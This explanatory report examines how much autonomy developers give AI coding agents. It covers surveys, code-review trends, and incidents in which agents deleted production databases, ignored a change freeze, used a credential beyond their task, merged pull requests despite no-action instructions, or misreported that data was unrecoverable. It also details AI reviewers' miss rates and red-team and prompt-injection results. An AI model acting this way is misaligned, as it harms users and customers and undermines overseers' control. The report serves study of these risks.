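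## Why do some developers and firms grant more autonomy than others?

Two developers with the same agent and the same kind of work can give it very different amounts of freedom. The difference comes partly from personal habit and partly from how each judges a particular request. At work, it also matters who gains from the extra speed and who bears the consequences of mistakes.

### Differences between developers

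*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half chose 4 or 5 for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

Ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Some developers gave higher ratings overall, which accounted for 27.6% of the variation, while differences between the average ratings of activities accounted for only 2.1%. The researchers suggest that product design may contribute, because many agents apply permission settings to a whole session or project, so a user who loosens them to run tests also loosens them for everything else.

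This doesn't mean that developers ignore the task. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern of trust across tasks. If one developer trusts agents with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, the two cancel out in the averages for each activity. Some of the 27.6% may only reflect how people use rating scales, since some respondents pick high numbers whatever the question.

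The sample was small and heavily screened. The researchers recruited in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They dropped 122 for problems such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks, 251 because the respondent finished in under 13 minutes, and 7 after reading them closely. One of those seven contained the words "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. The time limit removed only people recruited through social media and referrals, and it probably excluded some honest people who read quickly. But the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment groups. Most respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents daily, so the sample doesn't represent all developers.

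About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents were least likely to do this for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%) and most likely for using the internet or an outside service (36%). Approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, because familiar, harmless commands don't need it. But the survey didn't ask about allow rules, which let agents run certain commands without approval. A developer who has allowed every Python command might report few careless approvals only because they see few prompts.

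### Developers who know about incidents

Most respondents (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as code with a password written into it. Of those respondents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns.

Respondents who knew of an incident were more likely to approve actions carelessly, but the survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents made them careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. After adjustment for how often and how long respondents had used agents, the odds of careless approval were still 2.8 times as high in the group that knew of an incident (95% interval: 1.3 to 5.8), but the analysis couldn't adjust for workload or type of task. The order of events is also unknown. A developer who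 approves commands unread may be more likely to see an agent do something worrying, so the careless approvals may have come first.

The result suggests that warning developers about past accidents won't be enough, and so does another result from the same survey. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Higher stakes should make checking more worthwhile, so either these developers trusted other protections or they didn't adjust their checking to the stakes.

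### What changes a decision about one request

*Let the Agent Do It?* looks at individual requests rather than general habits. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and a survey based on those interviews. Of the 115 survey participants, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response to a permission request | Share of 107 respondents |
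|---|---|
| More likely to allow it if access is read-only | 98% |
| More likely to allow it in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow it if its scope is clearly limited | 81% |
| More likely to allow it if they trust the tool or vendor | 57% |
| Less likely to allow an agent to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 62% |
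| Would never allow administrator (root) access | 56% |

Risk and scope seem to matter more than trust in the tool. Trust still grows with use, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably. Relaxing oversight this way is reasonable while the agent keeps doing the same kind of job, but less so if the next job involves a production database, where a record of well-written tests is a poor guide to the danger.

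The interviews also show why it matters whether an action can be undone. One participant relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to delete files personally. The researchers suggest that permission prompts should state whether the user can reverse an action. Users can't easily tell this from the command alone, because a deleted folder, for example, can be recovered only if a copy exists.

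Time pressure can override all of this. One participant with three hours to deliver something described telling the agent to generate it, testing that it worked, and shipping it without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. So the same person may check an agent's work less carefully when a deadline is close, which would add to the variation that neither the developer nor the activity explains.

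People probably describe themselves as more cautious than they are, because an absolute rule is easier to state in a questionnaire than to follow when a deadline is close. More than half of these respondents said they would never allow certain kinds of access. In the survey of 203 developers, the share who often approved an action without close review varied only from 21% to 36% across types of action. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

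### What would make developers grant more

Of the 203 developers in the survey, 175 also gave usable answers about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Sixty-six percent wanted agents to be more reliable. Some wanted to see what the agent was doing and why (35%), to set firm limits on it (34%), or to be able to undo its mistakes (19%), and 59% mentioned at least one of these three.

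Greater reliability, limits on the agent and the ability to undo its actions would all make checking each action less worthwhile, under the simple rule for when to check. Better visibility instead makes checking easier and more effective, so a developer who asks for it wants to keep supervising the agent, and to do it better.

Developers don't always check what their agents did, even when they can. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, but only 20% of the 203 developers said they logged or audited agents' actions. Some may lack a convenient way to do so, and others may want a record but not want to spend time reading it.

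### When the employee gains and the employer pays

An employee who lets an agent run without asking for approval finishes sooner and may get the credit. If the agent causes an accident, the employee could lose their job, but the employer usually bears far more of the damage.

Employees feel some of this risk. Among the 203 developers, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Yet half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who did tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was weak (0.21). One respondent complained that agents added more work than they saved, then wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

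An output target makes the conflict worse because it raises the value of the employee's time without raising the employee's share of the loss. In the earlier example, a one-minute check was worthwhile once the user personally stood to lose about $16,700. If a target doubles the value of the employee's time, that threshold rises to about $33,300. An employee who bears a tenth of the damage would then check carefully only if the total damage could exceed about $333,000.

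Employees come under pressure to give agents more autonomy when their employer requires them to use AI and also expects more output. The requirement alone is less of a problem, because an employee can comply while approving every action by hand. The employer also gains from the extra output, so a firm that sets a target may be accepting some extra risk on purpose. But it could easily give up more checking than it meant to, because it can count merged code every week, while a skipped check leaves little trace and a serious loss may not come for years.

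### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented productivity target, set at an unnamed business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineering staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

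The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but rose as developers began using AI and then used it more. By April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to a developer's own use of AI. They found little sign of cheating, since the typical pull request got larger, not smaller.

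Code review changed much more than the target required. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Nearly all the lost human review was the more thorough kind. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The share of pull requests with comments apparently fell because reviewers had twice as much code and the same capacity for careful review, not because they had become lazier. They approved most of the extra code without comment.

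The study doesn't show how much of this the target caused, because AI use and automated review spread through the company at the same time. It also has no data on permission settings, so it doesn't show whether developers under pressure let their agents run more commands without approval. It does show how a company can reach its target while losing a form of control that the target doesn't measure.

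Other employers have made AI use a condition of the job. According to He and colleagues, Shopify told its whole staff that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase fired engineers who hadn't adopted the tools.

Some developers keep close control even when their employer requires AI. Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers at work for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), focusing on people who had adopted AI because their workplace required it. All 13 controlled the agent's work to some extent, and 9 carefully reviewed every change. But each session lasted only 45 minutes, and the developers knew researchers were watching. The sessions took place in autumn 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at some companies.

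### Do people still review code before it is merged?

A developer who lets an agent act without approval can still ask a colleague to review the result before merging it into the shared code. Estimates of how often this happens depend a lot on which projects researchers count and what they treat as a review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular public projects. They found no recorded review for 61% and no visible human involvement for 84%. Differences between projects explain much of this. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person was visibly involved in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. A maintainer may also read a change and merge it without commenting.

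The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed may also be changing quickly. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), it fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the same level as for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that counts as independent, but less if it counts as developers checking their own work.

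People can also review code less thoroughly without skipping review altogether. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public projects for AI research and development and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024. The researchers interpret this as reduced attention. It could also mean that the code has become wordier, since the same number of comments on twice as many lines would also halve the rate.

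People still appear to make the final decision to merge. Chung (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents and found that human accounts made nearly all the final merges. Agents could have made some of those merges through human accounts.

### Approvals from the technical lead's account

This happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its technical lead describes the case in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. It set GitHub to block any merge into the main code unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the tests had passed.

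From October 3 to October 16, 2026, all 263 merges covered by the study met this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. One Claude Code session would review a colleague's change, confirm that the tests had passed, and submit an approval, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary one by the technical lead.

Manji had made the decision on some of those 71 changes and the agent passed it on, while Manji had left the decision on others to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so neither the company nor an auditor can find out now. An engineer approved the other 192 merges, but one of the two engineers also used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked their findings.

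The agents could also change the rule, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Written instructions were less reliable than limits on the account. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. By October, Manji's agents had 45 written corrections to follow, 35 of which had no technical enforcement.

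Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and denying agents access to the settings that control merging. The company had not done this when the study ended. The study covers one firm with three engineers, and Manji managed both people who answered questions about reviewing. But any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same problem, and its records would look normal.

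### Is human review still worth requiring?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that firms should stop requiring people to review routine changes. People were never very good at finding deep bugs by reading code. When an agent writes hundreds of plausible lines, a busy reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. The required review then delays changes and gives false assurance. Monperrus would have an independent agent do the review and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

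The company with the doubled target offers some support for Monperrus's case. Its reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment, and the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. But a team can only reverse a faulty change once it notices the fault, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people missed, which would help Monperrus's case, but the study can't separate their effect.

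Monperrus has less evidence that agents can take over. The paper reports no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix a known problem in a real project, not whether it can notice a bug that nobody has reported. Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this.

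*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. It concludes that AI should assist human reviewers rather than replace them. But people may choose to review changes that already look promising, and a low merge rate could mean that the AI reviewers were right to object.

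Accountability is a stronger objection to giving agents more autonomy. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Reviewers wanted credible tests and a person who was clearly responsible for the change. An agent that was better at finding bugs wouldn't remove the need for a responsible person, because someone would still have to explain the code and repair it later.

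Two engineers at Bashi AI said review was useful when they checked a change against something other than the code itself. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. An agent could have done the same, so this example supports better checks more than human review. Monperrus is probably right that approving a routine change without reading it adds little. But even a perfect review before merging could not have stopped a command that deleted a database while the agent was still writing the code.

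### How two employers set limits

Some firms try to make autonomy safer by limiting what agents can reach. Vorwerck describes two that use auto mode, Claude Code's AI reviewer, for most work. One of them, Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a central system that inspects requests and restricts what the agents can do. These limits protect the company even when an employee is in a hurry, because the employee's permission setting doesn't remove them.

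Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each command by hand. Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." If more employees thought this way, the difference between their interests and their employer's would matter less.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026 and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. It records what the agents do and gives its engineers standard workflows. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, says that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records "would be very dangerous". He also set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

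These policies are sensible, but the evidence that they work comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent. Anthropic chose the customers and published their accounts on the day it announced auto mode as the default. Gusto's team found that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May, which shows that the reviewer intervenes but not how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Neither customer's account includes the number of harmful actions that auto mode failed to block.

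## What has gone wrong without approval, and who paid?

Coding agents have deleted live databases, overwritten source code and leaked passwords, sometimes without a permission prompt and sometimes after the user had approved the command. Users often bore the loss, but some accidents also left customers without service for a day or more, and at least one caused trouble for people who had probably never heard of the company using the agent.

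### 290 reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to a user's files. Most (205) were GitHub issues, in which users describe problems with a product. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

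Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved writing to files, usually overwriting something the user wanted to keep. Deletions made up 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords made up 17%. The damage reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because `~` stands for that directory unless the command marks it as an ordinary character.

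Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took a lot of work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A user who gives up approval prompts therefore can't count on the agent to report its own mistakes.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the action went ahead automatically, for example because the user had turned on bypass mode. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

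These two counts add up to 111, so six reports must fall into both groups. This could happen when a user can't make sense of a prompt and tells the agent not to ask again. The paper reproduces a Codex prompt that shows a dense script for changing one word in a file, with an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Picking that option saves a rule that allows every later `sed -i` command, even if the user didn't understand the script.

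The wider causes overlap too. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the products' safeguards contributed to 218. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's choice and the model's mistake both contributed to that loss.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

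Lemkin had in effect asked for manual approval, but only by instructing the agent. Replit's agent could still change the live database during the freeze, so apparently nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

The same thing happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction when it condensed the contents of its working memory, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). It began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Zhong and colleagues found that agents had not followed instructions in 56 of their reports, and that in 28 of those the instruction had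 been lost during a long session.

Lemkin's data loss was temporary. The agent told him he couldn't recover the data, but as The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Jack Vanlightly. Lemkin was both the user and the owner of the database, so most of the lost time was his own.

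### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. On the evening of February 26, he was using Claude Code in bypass mode to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes what happened in his newsletter, alexeyondata (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*), and in an interview with Rootly (*Hey Claude, where's my database?*).

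The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of them in a state file. Grigorev had put the new site in the same Terraform project as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised against it. He had also left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent began creating them while Grigorev was still taking this in, because bypass mode didn't make it wait for his approval.

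Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file over, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. Terraform's record now listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the record. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

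AWS found a hidden copy and restored the database about 24 hours later. Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and his students had no access to the platform for a day.

An approval prompt before the final command probably wouldn't have helped, since Grigorev knew what the agent was about to run and agreed with it. But a prompt about an hour earlier, before the agent created the resources, might well have prevented the accident. He could see that a hundred resources was far too many, and if he had refused to create them, there would have been no duplicates to delete. So bypass mode did contribute to the accident, by skipping that earlier prompt.

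Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He still uses agents because they save him so much time, but he now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. The change suggests he had underestimated the risk.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a login credential while working in the company's test environment, according to the founder's public post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

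Crane's post gives the model and mentions the project's written safety rules, but it doesn't give Cursor's approval setting, so the command may have run without an approval prompt, or somebody may have approved it. The word `volumeDelete` in the command should have worried anyone who hadn't asked for a deletion. But the command identified the volume only by a code, so a reader couldn't have told from it that the volume held live data.

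The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Railway later recovered the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It also changed its system so that customers can undo this kind of deletion for 48 hours. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and complains that Railway offered no way to limit what the token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

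### Which losses does the user feel?

| Who bears the loss | Examples | What the person choosing the setting feels |
|---|---|---|
| The user | About 48,000 working files; a personal website's database | Nearly all of it |
| The employer | The finished edit of a television season | Blame, extra work, perhaps a lost job |
| Customers | A day without a course platform; rental firms without bookings | Complaints and lost business, mainly if the user owns the firm |
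| Strangers | Drivers whose bookings had disappeared; people whose data a leaked password exposes | Very little, unless someone traces the harm back |

The first row includes some of the worst permanent losses. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. After ten successful tasks, the agent was clearing a test folder containing 614 pointers to the real files, and it followed them. It deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, as well as the Git data needed to restore them, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

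A personal website had a similar accident in July. Its developer had let Claude Opus 5 run commands by itself, with access to the live database. The agent wiped all 22 tables by giving that database to a tool as a "shadow" copy, which the tool empties before use. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer could recover most of the contents from backups and other sources. Both developers had good reason to care about the data, so misjudged risk or a lack of safeguards explains their accidents better than someone else bearing the loss.

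The cause is less clear in the television case. In October, the makers of the Swedish version of *The Challenge* lost the finished season weeks before its release and had to re-edit it from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both accounts could be true if a person had given the agent too much access.

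Users have no reason to turn approval prompts back on after an accident they don't notice. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user noticed the harm, the user never did, typically because an attacker had quietly copied a password or key. If the key opens a customer database, those customers may be harmed later without anyone connecting the harm to the agent.

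Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each owned the business that was hit, so they bore far more of the damage than an employee would have. They were also free to write about it, whereas an employee whose agent deletes a client's records has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the employer. Public accounts therefore probably overstate how much of the loss usually falls on the person who chose the setting. Even so, Crane's post describes losses that spread to other small businesses and their customers, who had no say in how the agent worked.

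### What incident reports can't show

The reports don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Zhong and colleagues found 290 reports in 26 months, while Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for a single study. The reports also don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous than Codex. There were 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but Claude Code may have had more users or more people willing to report problems.

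These reports can't show whether bypass mode adds risk. Actions had gone ahead automatically in 28% of them, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June. But the reports cover 13 products over an earlier period, some describe flaws that hadn't hurt anyone, and people may use bypass mode for different work. A fair comparison would need harm rates for similar sessions under each setting.

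Dramatic cases are overrepresented because someone who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to report the accident. The true share of accidents that cause permanent loss is therefore probably well below 40%. Leaks are underrepresented, because a victim who never notices one can't report it.

Early accounts of an incident can also be repeated after they stop being accurate. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Crane's post relies partly on the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote that explanation after the event, so it may not describe what led to the command. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone for good.

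Reports rarely establish that an approval prompt would have prevented the damage. In the 80 reports with automatic approval, nobody had the chance to refuse the action, but many users might have approved it. Prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80 actions if users had caught dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers (13.6%), and about 53 if they had done as well as the players who were looking for threats in scalex.dev's game.

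Even an attentive user might have approved the command that deleted the 48,000 files, because the developer wanted the agent to clear the test folder.

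## Can a sandbox or an AI reviewer stand in for the user?

A sandbox and an AI reviewer both reduce the effort a user spends on controlling an agent. A sandbox reduces the number of commands that need approval, and an AI reviewer usually judges the remaining ones within seconds, while the user does something else. Both let some harm through, as most users do when they review commands themselves.

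### What a sandbox saves and what it needs

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets terminal commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved sites. The operating system applies the same limits to any script or program that a command starts, including Python code that a broad allow rule lets through.

The user sees a prompt only when a command would cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. The same cut would reduce the 32 prompts in the 200-call job to about 5. That would help someone at the keyboard, but an overnight job would still stop at the first prompt.

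Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that the user has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Tests that download a package, for example, will fail until the user allows the site. Each exception increases the harm the agent could do. A network block could have kept PocketOS's agent from reaching the hosting provider where it deleted the live database, but a user whose project depended on that provider might well have allowed the connection.

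A sandbox gives little protection to the files an agent is supposed to work on. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the damage reached beyond the project folder in only 42% of cases. A boundary around the folder would have helped most in those cases.

Remote systems are easier to protect if the agent never has the credentials for them. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox. A separate program adds them to a push only after checking that the code is going to the permitted branch.

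Anthropic says its engineers have put more effort into containing agents than into any other approach, because it expects every AI reviewer to miss something. It also says many of its most surprising security failures involved containment.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

With auto mode, Claude Code's AI reviewer, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

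The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the output because an attacker might have planted instructions in it. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks information it needs. For instance, if the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

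Each decision has up to two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it objects, a slower stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
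| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer much less annoying to use but somewhat less safe. In a job with 200 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 17, while the two stages together would block about one. But the two stages together also miss two to three times as many dangerous actions as the filter alone.

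Wrongly blocking an action usually requires nothing from the user, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a tidier pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the commit history.

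Most blocks are probably mistakes, even though the reviewer blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a reviewer with these error rates would block about 48 harmless actions for every harmful one it stopped. Auto mode could therefore block something in a tenth of sessions, as Gusto reported, even if there was very little danger.

### The reviewers in Codex, Kiro and Copilot

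OpenAI's Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond the Codex sandbox. In the company's snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests that would have interrupted the user. Of the 7 it refused, Codex found a safer alternative for 4 and stopped to ask about 3. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as roughly 200 times fewer stops. At that rate, only about one in 17 jobs of 200 calls would stop for the user, so most overnight jobs could finish.

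Auto-review has more context than Anthropic's reviewer. According to OpenAI, it receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This access also exposes it to more text that an attacker could have written.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Its 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. OpenAI also found cases where testers could mislead Auto-review, and warns users not to treat it as a guarantee.

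Kiro's reviewer refers actions to the user more readily. In its week of use at Amazon, permission rules decided about 70% of actions, and the reviewer referred about 2% of the remaining 30% to the user, according to Giri and Raina. That is about 0.6% of all actions, or roughly one prompt in a 200-call job. This is far fewer than 32, but if the prompts were spread evenly, about 70% of such jobs would still stop at least once overnight.

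Copilot's version lets an action proceed if a model classifies it as clearly safe, and sends everything else to the user. GitHub has published neither the rules the model follows nor how often users overrule it (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*). Giri and Raina don't give a miss rate for Kiro either. Users of these two products therefore know roughly how much time the reviewer might save them, but not how much harm it lets through.

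### Less harm in flagged sessions

In its model-graded study of flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of the manual ones. It found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

The comparison depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that the reviewer had blocked. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

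People also choose their mode, which can skew the comparison. Auto mode looks better than it is if they keep manual approval for production systems, where mistakes are more serious, and worse than it is if they use auto mode for longer and more ambitious jobs.

The grading could also favour auto mode. The model had to judge whether the user had asked for each harmful action, a judgement that Claude Code's reviewer tends to get wrong. A grader with the same weakness would classify some of the actions that the reviewer mistakenly allowed as requested by the user. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each used.

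The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that sells auto mode, and it doesn't show that switching a given user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

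Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so the rate on unseen attacks may be higher. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates and focuses on unsolved design problems, such as how to get informed consent from a user whose task runs for days.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

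This is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded without a reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have helped a great deal. But the mode without a reviewer also lacks the sandbox, which may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

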